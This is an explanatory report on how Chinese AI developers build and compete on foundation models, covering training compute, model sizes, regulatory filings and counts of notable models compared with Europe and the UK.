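# China's AI Model Developers: How They Compete, and How Their Output Compares with Europe and the UK

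## What is a foundation model, and what does it take to build one?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The same model can draft a contract, correct a computer program or answer a question about a photograph, whereas earlier AI systems usually did one job each. Chatbots and coding assistants run on foundation models, and most well-known foundation models are language models, which produce text. Developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) identifies more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful models for anyone to download. They range from startups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai to large technology groups such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu.

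Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Their definition rests on the breadth of the training data and the range of possible uses, both of which are matters of degree. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which considered whether a regulator could use the definition, gives some easy cases. A large crawl of the web is broad data, weather records are not, and a model that only generates music has a narrow range of uses. Tencent's Hy-MT2, which translates among 33 languages, is harder to classify (OhmyNews, *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, November 2026). Analysts might disagree about whether it is a foundation model, so any national total depends partly on how the analyst applied the definition.

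### The basic terms

A model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts and that then determine the model's output for a given input. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

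Language models process text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Developers measure training data in tokens and charge customers by the token. China's National Data Administration plans better standards for measuring tokens and billing for them, according to NDTV Profit's *China Plans To Strengthen AI Token Standards In Computing Push*.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters used for each token and by the number of training tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, states that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model in the series, uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That works out to about 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. This rough estimate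 excludes later training and all earlier experiments.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters, far more than the 49 billion in that calculation, because it is a mixture of experts. In this design, much of the network consists of many small blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 per token, along with two shared ones that always run. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters per token, less than 4 percent of the total. The design reduces the arithmetic per token but not the memory needed, because the router may select any expert for the next token, so all of them must be kept in memory.

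Most businesses that use a model pay for access through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model running on the computers of its developer or another host. At launch in July 2026, Kimi K3 cost $3.00 per million tokens of input and $15.00 per million tokens of output, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). At those prices, sending in a 75,000-word book and receiving a 750-word summary would cost about 32 cents, plus a charge for any intermediate reasoning.

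Some developers also offer open weights, which means that anyone may download the model's parameters (the "weights") and run or modify the model. Moonshot AI did so with Kimi K3. In November 2026, by contrast, Alibaba offered Qwen4-Max Preview only through a monthly subscription, OhmyNews reported. Models with open weights are seldom fully open, because developers rarely publish the training data and code. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an exception, and provides the data, code, training logs and intermediate versions of six models along with the finished weights.

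Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, that imitate R1's step-by-step reasoning and cost less to run. A company can distill its own models, as DeepSeek did here, or a competitor's. Some American developers accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission.

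### Pre-training

Developers build a model in two main stages of training and then serve it to users. In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives a passage of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training software compares the predictions with the actual text, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next batch of text. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches that grew to 94.4 million tokens, which implies at least 350,000 rounds of adjustment. The result of pre-training is a base model, which can continue a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

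Developers use broad but selected data for this stage. DeepSeek combined web pages, program code, mathematics, scientific papers and other long documents, and increased the share of multilingual material. It removed web pages that software had generated in bulk, because training on such text can degrade a model. Developers can still use higher-quality machine-written text, and the mix behind *K2-Horizon* includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

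Pre-training also needs thousands of AI accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic, working together for weeks or months. The state-run newspaper Global Times gives two recent Chinese examples in *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures as more models are being trained*. China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview, released in early December 2026, on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. The delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators, finishing in June. Electricity use depends on the number of chips and the length of the run. Assuming, for illustration, that each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts including cooling and networking, China Telecom's 8,192 chips would need about 12 megawatts around the clock.

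Much of the staff's work is keeping such a run going. DeepSeek's engineers ran into repeated "loss spikes", sudden jumps in the prediction error, and returning to an earlier saved version of the model helped only for a while. They traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers and found two fixes, though they admit they do not fully understand why these work. Other specialists write kernels, the low-level programs that make the chips run efficiently. AI has begun to take over some of this work. Late in the development of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI had an early version of the model do most of the team's kernel optimization.

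Published training costs usually cover little of what it takes to build a foundation model. The best-known Chinese figure, $5.576 million for the base model behind DeepSeek-R1, excludes earlier research and trial runs, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* points out. It is therefore closer to the cost of one successful training run than to the cost of developing the ability to do one.

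### Post-training

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. DeepSeek's team first made several specialists from the same base, for areas such as mathematics, coding, following instructions and acting as an agent (carrying out a task over many steps with software tools). Each specialist trained on good worked examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes the better-rated kinds of answer more likely. Finally, the team combined the specialists into a single model by distillation. This model wrote its own answers, and training moved its choice of words toward what the specialists would have chosen.

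This stage uses far less text than pre-training, but the text is harder to get. Developers need expert examples, tasks with answers that a program can check, and feedback on answers that no program can check. To train agents, they also need sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments where a model can run code and make mistakes safely. Generating the model's attempts at tasks takes up a large share of the chips' time. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes Moonshot AI's reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, with sandboxes that persist over very long attempts.

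A developer can repeat post-training without repeating pre-training. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in November 2026, it kept the previous version's base model and attributed the improvement mainly to post-training, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*. Counting model versions can therefore overstate the number of pre-training runs.

### Serving

Serving, or inference, means running the finished model for users. The chips first process the user's whole input, then produce the answer one token at a time, making a new pass through the active parameters for each token. Kimi K3 stores most of its parameters in about four bits each, so the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than any single accelerator can hold. Moonshot AI recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators with fast links between them. Open weights of this size are free to download,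 but few organizations own the hardware to run them.

Operators store intermediate results so that the system can reuse earlier computation when many requests begin with the same long document or body of code. DeepSeek keeps these results on disk. Moonshot AI reported that stored results covered more than 90 percent of the input in coding work on its own API, and it charged a tenth of the normal input price for that part.

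After training, serving a model takes chips and electricity for as long as people use it, and the amount needed rises with traffic. Average daily use in China reached about 500 trillion tokens in June 2026, according to a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, covered in Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives the same figure. Each day's use is about 15 times the number of tokens in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's entire training text, although serving a token takes only about a third of the arithmetic of training on it. Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) gives the National Data Administration's figure for March, 140 trillion. Use may have more than tripled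 in three months, but the two bodies may also count different services.

### Developers and adapters

Only some of the companies that offer an AI model have carried out all these stages. Here, a developer is an organization that pre-trains its own model, and an adapter is one that builds on another organization's model. An adapter may download open weights and train them further on medical records, for example. It may also leave the weights unchanged and connect the model to its own documents, or put its own brand on a service that calls another company's API. Resellers do even less. In the city of Wuhu, for instance, a platform gives local businesses access to Qwen and DeepSeek so that the businesses don't have to build anything.

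China's rules draw a similar but not identical distinction. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a filing with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Services that directly call a model that has already completed filing need only register, which is a lighter procedure, according to the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. Local offices handle registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). By June 2026, 924 services had completed filing and 573 applications or features had completed registration.

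The 924 is a count of filings, not of developers or separately trained models. A company that significantly modifies another's model also needs a full filing, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026). This is a vendor's advice, not the regulator's text, but if it is right, the filings include many companies that adapted another's model. The list also leaves some models out, because tools for genuine internal use generally need no filing, according to the consultancy page AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* Some official announcements, such as Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), make the count harder to interpret by adding the totals for the two procedures together. Users can still identify the model behind a single application, because the CAC requires applications to display the name and filing number of the model they use,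 according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

A company can also train its own models and use or sell those of others. Tencent trains its own Hy models and sells access to DeepSeek's and Z.ai's in its marketplace. DeepSeek pre-trained the base of R1 but built the smaller distilled versions on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama. Laboratories have since moved toward training from scratch. By October 2026, three large companies from other parts of the technology industry were also training from scratch, according to The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*.

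### From Ernie Bot to December 2026

Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, while Chinese commentators were asking why the breakthrough had not happened in China. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, whose capability and low cost surprised investors worldwide. By June, Baidu, which had until then defended closed models, was also publishing model weights. Kimi K3 came close to the frontier (the most capable publicly released models) in July 2026, although its developer, Moonshot AI, ranked it behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The American companies have since pulled further ahead. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months, compared with a September estimate of three to six. When the Shanghai company MiniMax presented its M4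 model in early December, its founder, Yan Junjie, scored the model 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it.

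## Which Chinese companies build foundation models, and how has the field grown?

Chinese developers of foundation models fall into three groups. Internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance fund their models from their established businesses. Specialist laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI exist mainly to build models. More recently, companies from other industries, including a phone maker and a food delivery service, have started to train their own. Two of the best-known early startups have stopped competing to build general-purpose models, but more companies have entered the field than left it. The largest Chinese open-weight model now has about four times as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025.

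### Internet companies

Alibaba, which runs the shopping site Taobao, develops the Qwen models. Programmers in many countries use them because anyone can customize them, according to The Star's *China's top AI players*, a set of profiles by the news agency AFP from April 2026. Alibaba also uses the Qwen name for its consumer chatbot, which was called Tongyi until November 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). By January 2026 the app had more than 200 million monthly users.

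ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, which it launched in August 2023. Doubao had 172 million monthly users in December 2025, according to Caixin Global, and more than 300 million in July 2026, according to Teleamazonas' *Los principales actores de la inteligencia artificial en China* (2026). ByteDance also makes Seedance, a video generator whose cinematic clips have raised concerns about copyright and creative jobs.

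Tencent, the games company that owns the messaging app WeChat, released its first large model in 2023 and a chatbot in 2024. Observers saw it as the cautious one of the group, and its founder, Pony Ma, has compared its earlier AI work to a leaky boat. It has since increased its investment in its Hy models. In December 2025 it announced Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist, and by July 2026 it was testing an AI agent inside WeChat, which more than a billion people use.

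Baidu, China's main search company, had promoted AI for over a decade and hired prominent researchers by the time it introduced Ernie Bot in 2023. Despite this early start, the company still depends on search and online marketing, according to The Star.

### Specialist laboratories

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of a quantitative hedge fund. It became famous with R1 in January 2025, and by publishing its model weights it encouraged other Chinese companies to publish theirs. It released the V4 series in April 2026. By July it had reportedly completed a funding round that valued it at more than $50 billion.

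Moonshot AI develops the Kimi models. Its co-founder and chief executive, Yang Zhilin, returned to China from the United States. Two of its largest competitors, Alibaba and Tencent, are among its backers, according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot was first known for its chatbot, whose monthly users fell from 36 million in November 2024 to 9.67 million in September 2025. The company put more into its models, and now devotes 80 percent of its effort to basic research on them, Caixin Global reports. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, while user numbers were falling, and Kimi K3 a year later.

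Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It sells its GLM models mainly to businesses, including banks and health care providers. Programmers abroad have also become interested in recent versions. The US government put the company on its export blacklist in early 2025, citing national security.

MiniMax started with consumer products such as AI companions and video generators. Disney and other American entertainment companies are suing it for copyright infringement. M2, an open language model it released in October 2025, became popular with developers overseas. Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

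StepFun concentrates on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. It had released 29 models by the end of 2025, most of them multimodal. It supplies phone makers such as Honor, OPPO and ZTE and does not compete for chatbot users.

These differences are consistent with official records. In *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian analyzed more than 6,000 entries in China's registers of generative AI, updated to November 2025, and found that the leading developers were specializing and that private companies, rather than the state, drove development. The registers are only a rough guide to strategy, because developers usually enter a model family once and seldom report new versions.

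### Entrants from other industries

In October 2026, The Information described three newcomers: miHoYo, which makes the video game Genshin Impact; Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars; and Meituan, which delivers meals and groceries. It compared them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, respectively.

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, which tied it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the largest Chinese model until Kimi K3 appeared, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. Xiaomi had also released a trillion-parameter model by June 2026.

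China Telecom, a state-owned telephone and internet operator, is working at a smaller scale. Its Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion per token, according to Global Times' *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. It is close in size to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model in DeepSeek's series. In late November, China Telecom livestreamed the status of its training computers for three days, apparently to demonstrate the training process as much as the model.

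Huawei belongs partly in this group. It is best known in AI for its Ascend chips, but it has also trained its own large models, called Pangu.

### The tigers, and why two of them retreated

The field grew quickly in 2023. Within months of Ernie Bot's debut in March, ByteDance had launched Doubao, Tencent had its own model and DeepSeek had started work. Investors put large sums into new companies, six of which became known as the "AI tigers": Z.ai, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Wang Lixing, who runs the investment bank China Renaissance, told Caixin Global that speculative hopes for large models had driven early valuations. Investors later wanted evidence that the models had practical uses.

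01.AI was the first to retreat from foundation models. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor and former head of Google China, had founded it to train them, but in mid-2024 it turned to AI products for particular industries, such as games and legal services. Baichuan, founded by Wang Xiaochuan, the former chief executive of the search company Sogou, began cutting spending on base models at the end of 2024 and concentrated on health care.

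01.AI and Baichuan changed course mainly because of cost. A startup that wanted to offer a general chatbot had to pay for computing power and researchers, and then for advertising against companies that already reached hundreds of millions of people through their own apps. Later losses at two tigers that kept competing suggest what it would have cost to continue. Z.ai lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025, or about 12 yuan for every yuan of revenue. MiniMax lost roughly 3.6 billion yuan in the first nine months of that year. An industry product requires less of this spending because the company can adapt an existing model and sell it to a limited number of customers.

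### Is the field consolidating?

The number of startups competing to build general-purpose models has shrunk. Two of the "six tigers" have stopped competing, and by April 2026 AFP was applying the label to only three companies, Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot AI. Chatbot users have also shifted toward the internet companies, and Moonshot is one of the startups that has lost users.

Across the whole field, however, the number of companies training large models from scratch has probably risen, because newcomers such as Meituan, Xiaomi, miHoYo and China Telecom outnumber the two tigers that withdrew. By July 2026, at least five Chinese companies had released models with a trillion parameters or more: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and two newcomers from other industries, Xiaomi and Meituan.

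The official registers cannot show whether the field is growing, because they also list companies that only adapt existing models and do not record when a developer stops training. That would require a yearly list of companies that pre-train their own models. On the available evidence, The Information is right that the race is getting more crowded, though the newcomers are a different kind of company from those that left. None of the newcomers depends on selling AI models for its income, so they can absorb losses that a startup could not.

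### Growth in model size

Chinese developers have moved from models with billions of parameters, the norm in 2023 and 2024, to models with more than a trillion, according to the brokerage Donghai Securities, cited in Chang (2026), *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. Moonshot AI reached a trillion in July 2025, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Alibaba was also among the first to pass a trillion, with Qwen3-Max-Preview in September 2025.

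| Model | Release | Total parameters | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

Kimi K3 has 4.2 times as many parameters as R1, which came out 18 months earlier, and 1.75 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It uses about twice as many parameters per token as V4-Pro. Moonshot AI calculates in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that Kimi models were the largest open models for nine of the twelve months before K3's release. In July 2026, MiniMax was working on a model of nearly the same size as K3, with 2.7 trillion parameters.

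Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had different priorities. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, in the newsletter genaiassembling, Moonshot reasoned that developers of open models had improved post-training and given models more time to reason, but had kept most base models at around a trillion parameters. It expected open models to fall further behind the best closed ones if developers kept improving post-training without making the base models larger. DeepSeek designed V4 mainly to reduce the computation needed to process very long inputs. With a million-token input, V4-Pro needs only 27 percent of the arithmetic per token that DeepSeek's previous model needed, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.

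Parameter counts are an imperfect measure of how much effort went into training, because they leave out the amount of text. V4-Pro has 1.6 times as many parameters as Kimi K2, but by the rule of thumb for training compute, its pre-training took about 3.3 times as much computation. V4-Pro uses about 1.5 times as many parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 15.5 trillion for K2.

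### Growth in training compute

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the total training compute of many models and labels each estimate by reliability. The table gives its estimates for some leading models released up to the end of 2025, and the last column compares each with DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's label | Multiple of R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
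| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 1 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 125 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 17 |
| GLM-4.5 | China | August 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 1.05 |

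On these figures, xAI used 125 times as much compute for Grok 4 as DeepSeek did for R1, and 33 times as much as Alibaba did for Qwen3-Max. The second ratio is especially uncertain because both estimates behind it are speculative. Grok 4 is also an extreme case. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judges that it was probably inefficient for its size, and OpenAI seems to have used about an eighth as much compute to train GPT-5, released a month later. Qwen3-Max used slightly less than a quarter as much compute as GPT-5.

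More surprisingly, the largest Chinese training runs do not seem to have grown much. Around the middle of 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and four of them were Chinese:

- **Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus:** 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate that Epoch AI labels "low-precision"
- **ByteDance's Doubao-pro:** 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- **Z.ai's GLM-4:** 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- **Huawei's Pangu Ultra:** 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

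Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took just under 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 2.4 times the estimate for R1 but less than any of the four. Kimi K3 probably took more. If Moonshot AI trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, pre-training needed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Developers have since learned to get much better models from a given amount of computation, so models trained with similar compute can differ in ability. Moonshot AI, for example, says K3's design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2.

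All these figures are approximate. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even the better-documented estimates can vary between datasets. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one dataset and 4.6 × 10²⁶ in another.

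Using data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that the training compute of the ten largest Chinese language models at each date had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8 for models from the rest of the world. Over three years, that difference would widen the gap about 4.5-fold. But if the comparison uses only the largest model at each date, the rates are 3.1 and 4.2, and the gap widens only 2.5-fold. By April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap in training compute had grown, but not dramatically.

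Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Both Chinese companies spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so a company with a small budget has to run fewer experiments as well as train smaller models.

### Staff and the movement of researchers

Chinese laboratories are also much smaller than their American competitors. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, according to Qian in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Headcount is hard to compare across the whole field because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance employ many people who do not work on models.

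Estimates of the pay gap between American and Chinese laboratories vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. Adjusted for China's lower prices, the American salaries are about twice as high. Qian says Chinese laboratories pay roughly one-eighth as much as American ones. The two estimates may cover different people, since Epoch AI's comparison covers only researchers early in their careers, and companies compete hardest for a few senior ones.

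Several prominent researchers have moved from the United States to China, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI and Yao Shunyu of Tencent, but they are not typical. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to research cited by Qian. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Besides pay, Qian gives China's shortage of computing power as a reason to stay, because it leaves researchers there less free to try new ideas.

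The figure of 87 covers people who had already settled in American institutions by 2019. It does not measure how many younger researchers now stay in China after their studies, and the 13 who left US institutions did not necessarily go to China. Chinese companies are trying to recruit at home. In April 2025 Tencent announced 28,000 additional internships over three years, with an emphasis on technical staff, and ByteDance advertised more new AI jobs than any other Chinese technology company in the first ten months of that year.

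## How many foundation models has China produced compared with Europe and the UK?

China has produced more AI models than Europe on every measure that covers both. Its lead ranges from 15 to 1 in a count of notable models released in 2025 to less than 1.3 to 1 in a count of all documented models up to the end of that year. Figures for the UK vary most, because analysts disagree about whether to count models from Google DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by an American company, as British. No published list covers all foundation models and nothing else, so each of these counts includes some other kinds of model or omits some foundation models.

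### Notable models in 2025

The most widely quoted figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They use Epoch AI's list of notable models as of February 12, 2026.

| Country or region | Notable models released in 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | 50 |
| China | 30 |
| South Korea | 5 |
| Canada | 1 |
| France | 1 |
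| Hong Kong | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1 |
| Europe, including the UK | 2 |

All the European models counted came from France and the UK. Mainland China's total of 30 excludes Hong Kong's one model. The figures predate DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, which came out in 2026.

Alibaba built or helped build 11 of the Chinese models, more than five times the total for all of Europe. DeepSeek and Tsinghua University had four each; ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Z.ai had three each; and MiniMax had two. Ant Group, Baidu and a research institute in Shenzhen had one each. These figures add up to 33 because a model built by several organizations is counted once for each of them. An active developer can have few or no models in this count. Tencent trains its own Hy series but is not among the 20 organizations on Stanford HAI's chart, so it can have had at most one notable model.

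### What makes a model notable

Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, part of the documentation for its database, gives the criteria. Staff mark a model as notable if it meets any one of these:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance at the time on a task of real interest, usually shown by a recognized benchmark (a standard test)
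- comparable historical significance
- comparable importance for some other reason, in the judgment of Epoch AI's staff

Some of these criteria are unrelated to whether a model is a foundation model. One of Epoch AI's examples is GraphCast, a weather forecasting model. It qualifies because it outperformed other weather models, but it is too specialized to be a foundation model.

The cost criterion also becomes harder to meet as the largest developers spend more. If the most expensive model had cost $500 million to train, the threshold would be $5 million, only just below the published training cost of the base model behind DeepSeek-R1, $5.576 million. Developers that train cheaply have to qualify in other ways, such as through test results or user numbers.

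When a developer releases a family of models, Epoch AI prefers to list the version that used the most compute, and adds others only if they are notable in their own right. Alibaba often releases one generation of Qwen in many sizes, so its total is well below the number of models it offers for download.

The criteria leave room for judgment, and Epoch AI does not state them consistently. Its database overview sets the citation threshold at 1,000, while the documentation sets it at 5,000. Epoch AI has said that Chinese models have historically been less likely to appear on the notable list, which is why it used its full database to study trends in Chinese training compute. The count of 30 may therefore understate China's output by more than the count of 50 understates America's.

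### Did China's output double in 2025?

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 40 notable models from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe in 2024. According to the 2026 edition, the number of new models fell in 2025 in every major geographic area, including China. Press reports have said that China's output doubled, from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, but those two numbers appear in different editions of the report.

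The two editions differ because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, so the totals for earlier years had risen by the time Stanford HAI prepared the 2026 edition. The table shows each year's figures as Stanford HAI first published them, next to the world totals in the 2026 edition.

| Year | US, as first published | China, as first published | Europe, as first published | World total in the 2026 edition |
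|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 61 | 15 | 21 (EU only) | 119 |
| 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 | 98 |
| 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 | 95 |

Only the last column can show a trend, because all its figures come from one version of the data. Its figures fall by about a fifth between 2023 and 2025. The other columns contain incomplete early counts, and the definition used for the European column also changes.

The 2026 edition charts the earlier national figures without printing the numbers, but it reports that the American total fell to 50 in 2025 and the Chinese total to 30, so the revised figures for 2024 must be at least 51 and 31. Epoch AI's additions therefore more than doubled China's 2024 total, from 15 to at least 31. The revised world total of 98 leaves room for at most about 47 Chinese models, ignoring any that belong to two countries. On the current data, China's output of notable models fell by between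 one and about 17 in 2025.

The figures for 2025 will probably rise as well. Epoch AI usually adds the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months, and Stanford HAI copied the data only six weeks after the year ended. If the next edition puts China's 2026 total above 30, that will show growth only if the total also exceeds the revised figure for 2025.

### Where Google DeepMind's models belong

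Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there. A model with authors in two countries can count once for each, so national totals can add up to more than the number of models.

Applied literally, this rule would credit Gemini, Google's main family of models, to both the UK and the United States. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, has its headquarters in London and staff in both countries. Google formed it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014, with an American research team, Google Brain. However, the UK's total for 2025 is one, so nearly all of DeepMind's models must have counted as American only. Stanford HAI's figures for organizations also list DeepMind's work under Google.

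Epoch AI has not assigned DeepMind to the same countries in all its tables. In a table published with its analysis of the pace of AI progress, it credits Google DeepMind's models, including those of 2025, to both the UK and the United States, but credits Gopher and Chinchilla, which DeepMind released before the merger, to the UK alone. In a later table, it lists Google DeepMind under the United States alone.

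Stanford HAI counted 12 notable models from Google in 2025. If all 12 came from DeepMind and counted as British, the UK would have at most 13 and Europe at most 14. China's total would then be about twice Europe's, instead of 15 times as large, as in the published figures. DeepMind may have produced fewer than 12, because Google has other research teams.

The table that credits both countries ranks models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Among 2025 models scoring above 100, it lists 14 entries from China, 13 from Google DeepMind and one, Mistral Medium 3, from continental Europe. The UK is almost level with China if DeepMind's models count as British. However, the table includes only models that Epoch AI could score, and it lists several versions of some models. Four of DeepMind's entries, for example, are versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

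It makes sense to credit the UK with a share of DeepMind's models when comparing where AI researchers work, but the models belong to the United States when comparing which country's companies own and control them. Either way, the UK's position depends heavily on one laboratory, whereas at least nine Chinese organizations contributed to China's total.

### Models above a compute threshold

Another way to count is to include every model that Epoch AI calls "large-scale", meaning that its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 7 billion parameters would pass that threshold after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. That is modest by current standards, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 100 times as much compute. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, says that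 training at the threshold costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Epoch AI's data run to about September 2025 and credit more than half of large-scale models to the United States and a quarter to China. All other countries share the remaining quarter or so, including the European Union with 45 models and the UK with 42, or 87 together. China must therefore have produced more large-scale models than the EU and the UK combined, though these figures do not show how many more.

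China's share of models shrinks as the compute threshold rises. In mid-2025, four of the 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP were Chinese, or about 12 percent.

Country totals also depend on the rules for assigning models to countries. Epoch AI assigns an international organization's models to the country of its headquarters and puts joint projects between developers from different countries in a separate "Multinational" category. Our World in Data adds a joint project to the total of each country involved, so a model that a British university built with an American company would raise the UK's total in its version but not in Epoch AI's.

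Older versions of the data also give very different totals. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* credited 14 models to the EU and six to the UK. About a year later, the figures were 45 and 42. New releases alone are unlikely to explain the sevenfold rise in the UK's total. Epoch AI may also have added older models or changed how it classified DeepMind.

### All documented models

Europe does much better in a count that also includes small and little-known models. Stanford HAI gives these totals in the policy chapter of the 2026 report, again using Epoch AI's data:

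| Country or region | Documented models up to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | 1,618 |
| China | 849 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 666 |
| of which UK | 229 |
| of which France | 141 |
| East Asia and Pacific, excluding China | 330 |
| Canada | 125 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 74 |

These cumulative totals cover all the models in the database up to 2025, so they are not directly comparable with the annual figures of 30 and two.

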